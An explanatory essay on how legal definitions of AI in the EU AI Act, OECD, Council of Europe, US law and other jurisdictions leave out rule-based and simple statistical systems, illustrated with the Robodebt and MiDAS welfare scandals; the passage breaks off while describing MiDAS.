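# Legal definitions of AI and the harms of non-agentic systems they leave out

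## What a legal definition of AI decides

A statute's definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which software the statute covers. The United States Congress included a definition in its defence authorisation act for 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published another in 2019, and the European Union based its AI Act of 2024 on a third. Many such definitions mention autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives or a capacity to infer. Much of the software that has harmed people has little of any of these features. It applies fixed rules or calculates an average, and an official or a company acts on the result. Whether an AI law regulates such software depends on the exact wording of its definition and on what the law requires of systems that meet it.

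Article 2 of the EU's AI Act lists whom the Act applies to, and almost every entry depends on the term "AI system", including those for the providers, deployers, importers and distributors of such systems. Article 3(1) defines the term. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) separates setting a law's scope from defining its terms, since lawmakers should use the term "AI" to set the scope only if they can define it well. The duties that the Act places on AI systems do not apply to software that falls outside the definition, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm.

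No step in that sequence depends on how much damage the software does. Harm matters under the Act only afterwards, for example when providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, including deaths. But in the amended text of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident is by definition an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so nobody has to report a death under the Act if a spreadsheet formula led to it.

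The Act's outright bans also apply only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Article 5 forbids AI systems that score people on their social behaviour over time, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. If an authority's staff wrote a fixed table of points and ordinary software added them up, the scoring would probably escape the ban, because the Act's explanatory recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The authority would then still be bound by data protection and consumer law but not by the AI Act, whose fines for prohibited practices reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

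### Agentic, tool-like, narrow, rule-based and statistical systems

An agentic system pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. A shopping assistant is agentic if it responds to a request for a birthday present under €50 by searching several shops, choosing a present and paying for it. A non-agentic, or tool-like, system returns an output when someone uses it and takes no further action. An email spam filter is tool-like because it only marks each incoming message as spam or lets it through.

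A narrow system, such as a chess program, does one task or a few related tasks. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote and learns nothing from data, like library software that adds twenty cents for each day a book is late. A simple statistical model has a fixed form, such as an average or a logistic regression (a standard formula for turning a few facts into a probability), and its makers estimate at most a few numbers from data. A very simple one forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

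The labels overlap. "Agentic" and "tool-like" describe how software acts, "narrow" describes how much it can do, and "rule-based" and "statistical" describe how people built it. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is tool-like but not narrow. A chess program is narrow, and may be rule-based or may have learned from millions of games.

The EU Act mentions autonomy but does not exempt tools. The European Commission considers software independent enough if a person types in the input and the software produces the output by itself, and it gives the spam filter as an example of an AI system. An annex that the EU's legislators added in 2026 also treats tools as AI systems. It sorts AI systems into types for the bodies that certify them, with one code for expert systems and other symbolic AI and another for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The software that the EU definition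 does leave out is mostly rule-based or a simple statistical model, and it is excluded because it does not meet the requirement to infer.

### The definition gap and the duty gap

An AI law can leave a harmful system unregulated in two ways. In a definition gap, the law does not apply because the system does not meet its definition of AI. In a duty gap, the system meets the definition, but the law attaches no obligation to it.

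By design, the EU AI Act imposes almost no duties on most of the systems that meet its definition of AI. The European Commission writes that the "vast majority" of AI systems "will not be subject to any regulatory requirements under the AI Act". The prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the transparency rules each apply to a limited set of systems.

The Commission lists fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as examples of AI systems, so they meet the Act's definition. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that rates people's creditworthiness, but the same entry exempts software that detects financial fraud. The high-risk rules therefore don't protect a customer whose bank wrongly freezes an account because of a fraud model's output. Similarly, Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals but not car or home insurance.

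Article 4 of the EU AI Act places a duty of AI literacy on providers and deployers of all AI systems, even those that pose little risk. The duty was already light, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made it lighter. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

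The two gaps feel the same to the person affected, but they need different fixes. Adding car insurance to Annex III would not bring in software that is not an AI system, and widening the definition would not add car insurance to the list. The list is easier to change. The Commission must review it every year and can amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Act gives the Commission no such power over the definition in Article 3(1), so changing its wording would require the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. The Commission's guidelines can influence how people read the definition, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on its meaning.

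### Four tests that keep systems out

Laws exclude systems by technique, by human role, by generality or capability, and by listed use. Most laws combine several of these.

A technique test classifies software by how it came to produce its outputs, and in particular by whether it learned from data or infers in some other way. The word "infers" in the EU definition sets such a test. The European Commission interprets it as excluding database queries, standard spreadsheets and a chess program that searches through possible moves with a hand-written scoring formula. But the Commission does count some software that did not learn from data as AI, such as early medical expert systems, which draw their conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied and engineers encoded.

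A human-role test depends on how much of the decision a person makes. Schuett offers a definition from EU data protection guidance, "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement", and notes that it excludes software that only makes suggestions. Lawmakers can set the threshold almost anywhere. The autonomy element of the EU Act sets it very low, so it excludes only software that people operate entirely by hand. A rule that exempted any system whose output a clerk signs off on would set it very high and could exclude a great deal of software.

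Schuett treats automated decision-making as one capability among others. One reason to handle it separately is that it depends as much on how an office uses the software as on the software itself. A risk score that someone weighs as a suggestion in one office becomes a decision in another where the computer acts on it automatically. The Commission makes the same point about hiring software, whose recommendations become decisions once an employer applies them automatically.

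A generality or capability test depends on what the software can do. The EU Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. To qualify as one, a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Spam filters and benefits calculators fall far short of this standard. Some laws cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above a legal threshold of training compute or capability. These laws leave out all narrow systems, regardless of how they work or whom they affect.

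Last, a listed-use test turns on what people use the software for. Annex III is such a list. It names particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and elections

The EU Act applies this test after its definition of AI, so a system that fails the test falls into a duty gap. If a law put the list in its definition instead, leaving out the same system would create a definition gap.

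Schuett recommends combining tests, with the example of a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from examples that people have labelled). Combining tests excludes harmless systems and makes the boundary easier to find, but each condition joined by "and" can only shrink the set of systems covered. The example regulation would not cover police use of face recognition trained without labels.

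### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schuett calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation in light of the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should have covered. A definition can be both. Game-playing programs are an example of over-inclusion, since many definitions of AI cover them but hardly anyone thinks they need regulating. To illustrate under-inclusion, Schuett borrows the example of a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude the car because it performs badly, even though its poor performance is what makes it dangerous.

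Concern that a definition was too broad has stopped at least one oversight effort before it properly began. In 2017 New York City's council set up a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems, meaning software, built with any technique, that makes or informs decisions about people. As O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts, a city agency argued at a hearing that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. The task force spent much of its eighteen-month term on the question, and by the end it aimed only to define which systems should come under oversight.

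How much an over-inclusive definition matters depends on how many duties follow directly from it. In a single-stage law, where every covered system is subject to all the duties, a wide definition puts real burdens on harmless software. The EU Act has two stages. If a harmless spam filter passes the wide first stage, its maker only has to meet the literacy duty and check the lists. But if the first stage excludes a harmful system, no later article applies to it. So in a two-stage law under-inclusion looks like the worse mistake, at least if the boundary is clear enough for companies to know which side they are on. Schuett also says legal definitions should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and doubts that any definition of AI can meet all these requirements.

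Whether a definition has either fault depends on the law's purpose. Leaving out a benefits calculator is a fault in a statute that protects people from wrongful decisions, but not in one against catastrophic misuse of frontier models. The EU Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems". This aim is only limited help in deciding what the definition should cover, because it already depends on what counts as an AI system.

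### What the EU definition governs in December 2026

The EU definition has applied since February 2025, but many of the duties that depend on it have not started. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to begin applying in August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

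| Date | What starts to apply | Term that fixes coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions | AI system |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | General-purpose AI model |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application | Both |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content from older systems | AI system |
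| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | AI system |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | AI system |

In December 2026, software that meets the definition of an AI system is subject to the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the literacy duty. An employer that ranks job applicants with a trained model is using an AI system for a purpose listed in Annex III, but the high-risk rules will not apply for another year.

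The high-risk rules may never apply to some systems. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union extended this exemption to whole product lines, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the rules start can keep selling identical units with no new obligations. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

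## How the main definitions use autonomy, adaptiveness and goals

Nearly every date in the EU timetable depends on the term "AI system", and the Act takes most of the wording of its definition from the OECD. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. Most of the regulatory ones derive from a few sources, chiefly the OECD's papers and a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Aspen Digital's handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) sorts the definitions in existing and proposed laws into four families, one of which began with the US defence authorisation act for 2019.

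Texts in the same family often differ by only a few words, but "varying levels of autonomy" can be a condition in one and a passing remark in another. To test each wording, suppose a bank trains a model with thousands of parameters on its past loans, then freezes it so that it learns nothing after installation. A clerk types in an application, and the software returns a score and does nothing more until the clerk types in the next one. This loan scorer is tool-like, so if a definition's words on autonomy, adaptiveness or goals excluded tools, they would exclude it.

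In the table, a feature is necessary if the definition excludes software without it, and optional if the definition mentions it but also covers software without it.

| Text | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | Objectives | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Mentioned, at "varying levels" | Absent | Necessary, "human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Optional | Optional | Necessary, "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs |
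| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | Necessary, but a very low level is enough | Optional | Necessary, "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Optional | Optional | Necessary, "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs |
| US defence authorisation act for 2019, section 238(g) | One of several alternatives | One of several alternatives | Mentioned in one alternative | Fits any one of five descriptions |
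| US Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2021 | Absent | Absent | Necessary, "human-defined" | Builds models by automated analysis and uses them |
| UK white paper, 2023 | Defining characteristic | Defining characteristic, which training before use can satisfy | Absent | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Mentioned, at various levels | Mentioned, at various levels | Necessary, as given to the system | Infers outputs |

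### The OECD's wording of 2019 and 2023

The OECD's first definition covered any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A second sentence added that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition did not require learning or inference, so taken literally it covered much ordinary software, including a library program that refuses loans to anyone with unpaid fines.

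Member countries approved a revision in November 2023. The version that the OECD now publishes also requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision added content, such as text and images, to the list of outputs, and replaced human-defined objectives with explicit or implicit ones. The definition now covers autonomy and adaptiveness together in its closing sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." This sentence describes systems that already count as AI and sets no minimum for either property, so the loan scorer qualifies even though it has no adaptiveness.

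The change to objectives made the definition wider. In an explanatory memorandum published the following March, the OECD (2024) illustrates implicit objectives with a driving system that has a rule to stop at red lights. The rule serves aims that nobody stated in the software, such as obeying the law and avoiding accidents. Almost any program has an objective in this sense, whether it learned from data or follows hand-written rules, so the word "objectives" excludes very little. The OECD also includes among the typical applications of AI "intelligent decision support systems", which advise a person who then decides.

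### How the European Commission reads the EU definition

The OECD covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, but the EU's legislators moved them into the definition itself. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

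The European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition in its guidelines. Recital 12 of the Act describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Only software that people operate entirely by hand fails this condition. The loan scorer passes because the clerk enters the facts of an application but does not control or specify the score.

On this reading, the autonomy element excludes almost nothing that the rest of the definition would include. A basic drawing program lacks autonomy because every line follows the user's mouse, but it does not infer anything either. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", since the capacity to infer allows a system to produce outputs by itself. The degree of autonomy matters more later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to design human oversight for it.

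Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. Recital 12 describes it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input can produce a different result. A loan scorer that kept learning might give an application 640 points in January and 610 in June. The bank's scorer no longer learns and gives the application the same score every time, but it is still an AI system. The Commission also considers a system's whole life, and accepts that an element of the definition may be present during development and absent during use. The scorer learned to turn applications into scores during training, so it does not matter that its learning stopped before the first customer applied.

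The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point. In describing software that it would exclude, the Commission mentions systems with a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output" and says that software built on classical rules of thumb may lack the adaptability of systems that learn from experience. The guidelines therefore treat adaptiveness as optional under one heading but count its absence against a system under another. The passages can be reconciled if "adjust" means that the output responds to patterns in each new input, as the frozen loan scorer's does. The Commission does not say this, and a company that wanted to keep a frozen model outside the Act could quote the exclusion passage in its favour. The argument would be weak, because the Commission's examples of AI systems include spam filters and image classifiers, and it does not require them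 to keep learning.

Objectives can be explicit, as when a developer programs a system to minimise a numerical measure of error, or implicit, as when an observer deduces them from the system's behaviour or training data. The Commission distinguishes both from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider designed it for. In its example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work.

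The distinction between a system's objective and its intended purpose affects how the Act regulates it. The loan scorer's objective is to predict repayment, which would be the same if a researcher used it only to study old loans. Its intended purpose is to assess applicants' creditworthiness, which puts it on the Act's high-risk list. The "objectives" in the definition have little to do with the goal-seeking of agents, since a system can have an objective and do nothing to pursue it beyond returning its output.

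The legislative history also suggests that the words on autonomy were not meant to exclude tools. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which IAPP's *International Definitions of Artificial Intelligence* reprints, mentioned neither autonomy nor adaptiveness. It covered software that was built with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning and statistical approaches, and that generated outputs for human-defined objectives. The final Act dropped the list and made inference the test, and this change narrowed the definition far more than the reference to autonomy did.

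### The Council of Europe's copy

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. According to the accompanying report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty's drafters took the definition from the OECD's 2023 revision, partly so that countries would share a vocabulary. Autonomy and adaptiveness are again matters of degree with no minimum. The report contrasts AI systems with simpler traditional software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons", a phrase that also appears in recital 12 of the EU Act.

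According to the treaty's explanatory report, countries that join may make the definition more specific in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". Exempting all software that merely advises officials would be hard to reconcile with those words, although the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Other provisions reduce the burden on harmless tools. The treaty concerns systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and its measures are meant to vary with the severity and probability of harm.

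The commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the United States, which are not members of the Council of Europe, among the early signatories. The United States thus signed a treaty whose definition differs from both general definitions Congress had enacted.

### Two definitions in United States law

Congress wrote the older definition into section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. It consists of five descriptions, and software needs to fit only one of them:

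- a system that handles changing and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data
- a system that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
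- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting

The list resembles the scheme in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which groups definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether the standard is human behaviour or rationality. The first description mentions both autonomy and learning, but either is enough because "or" joins them. Goals appear only in the last description. The loan scorer qualifies under the description of machine learning techniques alone. The definition is also open-ended, because under the statute AI "includes" these five things.

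Read literally, section 238(g) might also cover some rule-based software. Working out a household's entitlement to food assistance takes human thought when a caseworker does it by hand, and a program that applies the same rules arguably "solves" that task. The exclusion of rule-based systems in US federal policy comes from the executive branch, not from the statute's wording.

Congress's later definition, from January 2021, is in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter of the U.S. Code, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It repeats the OECD's 2019 wording on human-defined objectives but omits the OECD's sentence on autonomy, and it does not include adaptiveness. Under this definition, AI systems perceive real or virtual environments, abstract what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options for information or action.

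The words "in an automated manner" affect whether the definition covers rule-based software. In a 2019 paper quoted by Sun and colleagues, the OECD had said that models can be built from data or expert knowledge, "by humans and/or by automated tools like machine learning algorithms". Congress mentioned only automated analysis. The bank's scorer meets the definition because a training program built its model from records of past loans. A benefits program whose "model" is a set of rules that officials wrote probably doesn't. The chapter mostly sets up research programmes and committees, so the wording matters mainly when a President or an agency borrows the definition for something else.

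### Executive orders and budget office memoranda

Presidents have borrowed both definitions. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to follow a set of principles when using AI and to publish a yearly inventory of their uses. The order took section 238(g) "as a reference point" for defining AI. It exempted AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation, along with defence and national security systems and research. It did not address whether simple models or hand-written rules counted as AI, and left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to supply further definitions.

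President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) instead. Its separate definition of "crime forecasting" included forecasts "generated without machines and based on statistics", such as historical crime figures. The drafters could evidently write a definition that ignored technique when a particular use concerned them.

In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set out how agencies should carry out that order. The memorandum used the earlier definition in section 238(g), so it defined AI differently from the order it implemented. OMB had received 208 public submissions on its draft, and one commenter called the definition too narrow and inconsistent with the order. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for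 Agency Use* (2024) that the statute requiring the memorandum, the AI in Government Act of 2020, itself refers to section 238(g).

Other commenters had asked OMB to include automated decision systems by name. OMB declined because such a system "does not always rely on AI to perform a certain task". This is true, but it does not address the concern of the commenters, who wanted agencies to apply the safeguards to decisions that software makes about people.

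M-24-10 also includes four notes on how agencies should interpret the definition. Under these notes, agencies should count machine learning in all its forms, including generative AI, and systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", with or without human oversight. No other general text states as plainly that tools are AI. The loan scorer needs at least a little independence from the clerk to count as AI under the EU Act, but none under the memorandum.

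The memorandum also notes that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify as covered AI", whatever its number of parameters, type of model or amount of training data. An agency is therefore using AI if it applies a formula of three numbers, each estimated from old claims, to predict which benefit claims contain errors. The European Commission excludes some software of this sort, such as systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, so a very simple learned model can count as AI in a US federal agency but not in the EU.

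The remaining note excludes from AI "robotic process automation", meaning software that copies a clerk's routine keystrokes and clicks, and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly, as a macro recorder does. The memorandum therefore does not cover a program that applies a statutory income limit, even if it wrongly turns families away. If the agency adds a model that estimates each family's income from other data, the program's behavior is no longer defined "only" by human rules. OMB's requirements would still apply only to the functions that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system, so a faulty rule elsewhere in the program could remain uncovered.

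Together, the notes on simplicity and on rules place the boundary at learning from data, so the definition covers software whose numbers were estimated from data but not software whose numbers an official chose. Suppose two agencies flag claims for investigation when a points total passes 50. One estimated its points from past fraud cases, and the other had a committee agree on them. OMB's safeguards could apply to the first agency's tool but not the second's, though a claimant under investigation would notice no difference. A programmer can easily check which side of the boundary a tool falls on, but the boundary does not depend on harm to claimants.

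The European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, but the note on rules also appears to exclude them if their behaviour comes only from rules that people defined. Both the memorandum and recital 12 exclude software that runs on such rules, but the EU makes an exception for rules used in logical inference.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and on 23 January he ordered officials to review all the actions that agencies had taken under it. His 23 January order kept the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), as the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show. In April OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

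The new memorandum was instead meant to speed up the adoption of AI and remove what it called unnecessary bureaucracy. But it kept section 238(g) and repeated all four notes word for word, including those on simple systems and human-defined rules. It also quoted a statutory definition of an "artificial intelligence system" that covers "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms". "Static" describes a model like the loan scorer, which does not change after training. Two administrations with opposite views on AI regulation used identical wording, which suggests that they did not disagree about the boundary.

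The memoranda also affect what the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) applied the wording on simplicity and rules to the inventories that agencies publish, and the 2025 round relied on M-25-21. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies had to report each "high-impact" use individually, but for certain other kinds of use they could just certify that such uses existed. A purely rule-based eligibility system need not appear in an AI inventory. Someone searching these inventories for the software behind a wrongful refusal of benefits could get the impression that no software was involved.

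### Where the wording could still exclude tools

None of the texts discussed so far excludes the loan scorer. The UK and South Korean definitions are harder to judge because autonomy and adaptiveness are more prominent in them.

The UK government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of setting out a rigid legal definition. According to the paper, the combination makes a system's outputs hard to explain, predict or control. The paper did not mention objectives. On a quick reading, it covers only software that keeps learning and acts without people, which would leave out most tools.

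The details of the white paper suggest a broader reading. Its "adaptivity" includes systems that developers train only once, and refers to finding patterns in data that people cannot easily see. This is much closer to the capacity to infer in the EU definition than to adaptiveness after deployment. One of its examples of autonomy is a healthcare triage system that recommends treatments to a medical professional or directly to a patient. If a system that makes recommendations to a doctor is autonomous enough, so is one that shows a score to a clerk. The white paper was a non-binding policy document, so this reading guided regulators but created no duties.

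South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and judgement. It defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives, with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. The EU definition says that a system "may" be adaptive, but the South Korean one does not include that word. A lawyer for the bank could therefore argue that an AI system under the Act must have at least some adaptability, and that a frozen scorer has none.

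The argument is possible but not strong. "Various levels" can include very low ones, and the phrase comes from OECD vocabulary, which treats adaptiveness as a matter of degree. A strict reading would also exclude most commercial machine learning, since developers commonly freeze a model before release and update it later in a new version. Nothing else in the definition suggests that the legislature meant to exclude these systems. Still, of the binding texts compared here, South Korea's would give a court the most room to exclude a tool for lack of adaptiveness.

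In the EU, the comparable risk concerns autonomy. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so judges could decide that "autonomy" must mean more than producing an output from typed-in data, perhaps reasoning that legislators would not have added a word that excludes almost nothing. But the rest of the Act is strong evidence against that reading. Its high-risk list includes AI systems that assist judges in researching facts and law, which by their nature leave the decision to a person. That entry would apply to nothing if advisory tools were not AI systems.

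The binding texts do not really exclude tool-like machine learning for lacking autonomy, adaptiveness or objectives, though there is slight doubt about South Korea's. Where harmful tools of this kind escape regulation in the EU, the more likely cause is a gap in the duties the law imposes. The words that exclude software are "infers" in the EU, OECD and Council of Europe texts, "in an automated manner" in the US Code, and "human-defined rules" in the OMB memoranda. All of them exclude software based on how it was built, so a fully automatic rule-based system can fall outside the definitions while an advisory tool that learned from data stays inside.

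### Agents without a definition

The EU Act does not say what an agent is, as it would be expected to if its definition of AI were aimed at agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards that support it use "agent" as a legal category. They consider this deliberate, because the legislators wanted a definition that would not need updating with each new type of software.

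Nannini and colleagues check the general definition element by element and find that an agent satisfies each one. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before every action and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers an agent that accumulates memories or changes its plan after a failed step. An agent's outputs also influence the environment directly, for example when it sends emails or moves money. The loan scorer satisfies every required element too, so the definition cannot distinguish it from an agent.

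Nannini and colleagues distinguish an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls on other software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself and adjusts to the results. Article 3(1) requires none of this. The OECD has also not written a separate legal definition of agentic AI. In a February 2026 publication, it compared features of agentic AI with its existing definition and suggested sorting agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

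The lack of a category for agents has left their providers with little official help. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had issued no guidance specific to agents, and the Act's official help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start by listing the agent's actions, the systems and data it connects to, and the people it affects. Under the Act, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list, and so is a tool that only ranks applicants' CVs for a recruiter. A customer service agent that issues refunds can spend a company's money, but it mainly faces transparency rules unless it also feeds into decisions on credit or insurance.

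## Recorded harms from rule-based and simple statistical systems

The software behind several public scandals was much simpler than an agent, and simpler even than the bank's loan scorer. Courts, inquiries and ministries have described five of these systems in enough detail to test the definitions on them. Australia's welfare agency used one to find supposed overpayments, and Michigan used another to find unemployment fraud. A Dutch agency scored students on their risk of misusing a grant, England's exam regulator calculated grades for exams that students had not sat, and Britain's Post Office kept its branch accounts on software called Horizon. Each system ran a fixed calculation, and the harm came from what officials or an automatic procedure did with the result.

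### Robodebt

Australia adjusts many welfare payments every fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for the fortnight, and the payment goes down as earnings go up. The tax office has a different record, the total wages that employers paid each person over the whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used the yearly total to check the fortnightly reports, in a programme that Australians came to call Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which examines the conduct of six people involved, sets out the procedure:

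1. The software took a person's wages for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, it compared this average with the earnings that the person had reported.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not show this, the agency demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

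Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She draws benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reports earnings of zero. Her wages over the year average A$500 a fortnight, and the agency treats this average as her income in each fortnight she was on benefit. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, the agency disregards the first A$150 of income and cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of A$500 would reduce her benefit by half of A$350, or A$175. Over the 13 fortnights the agency claims that it overpaid her 13 × A$175 = A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

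Someone who earned A$500 every fortnight, and hid it while drawing benefit for 13 of them, would have the same records, with A$13,000 at the tax office and 13 reports of zero. That person really would owe A$2,275. The software had no data to tell the two apart, so its accuracy depended on the assumption that people earn steadily all year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for a later inquiry, wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. Students were particularly exposed to errors because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

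During a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members had debts that the agency had instead worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and the judge thought their claims weak. A royal commission later found that the policy had resulted in at least three known suicides, RNZ (2023) reported.

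Some officials knew of the problem before the programme started. Legal advice from 2014 warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. Public criticism was loud by the end of 2016, and the agency paused the system in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the system was operating consistently with the law, so the agency switched it on again. The system stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman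 in 2017. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions to the Commission were not admissible in a criminal trial.

The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the A$751 million. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million for about 394,000 people, or roughly A$280 each before legal costs. Evidence that the royal commission uncovered then led to a new settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, and the total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). That is more than the government had ever claimed in averaged debts. Two months later the class action's funder appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*,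 2026). In September Parliament passed a law so that the compensation would not count as income when the government calculates victims' benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared unemployment claims with employers' records and flagged mismatches as possible fraud. From October 2013 it also decided the cases. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud and imposed penalties automatically. Lawyers for the claimants alleged that the software spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income over fortnights.

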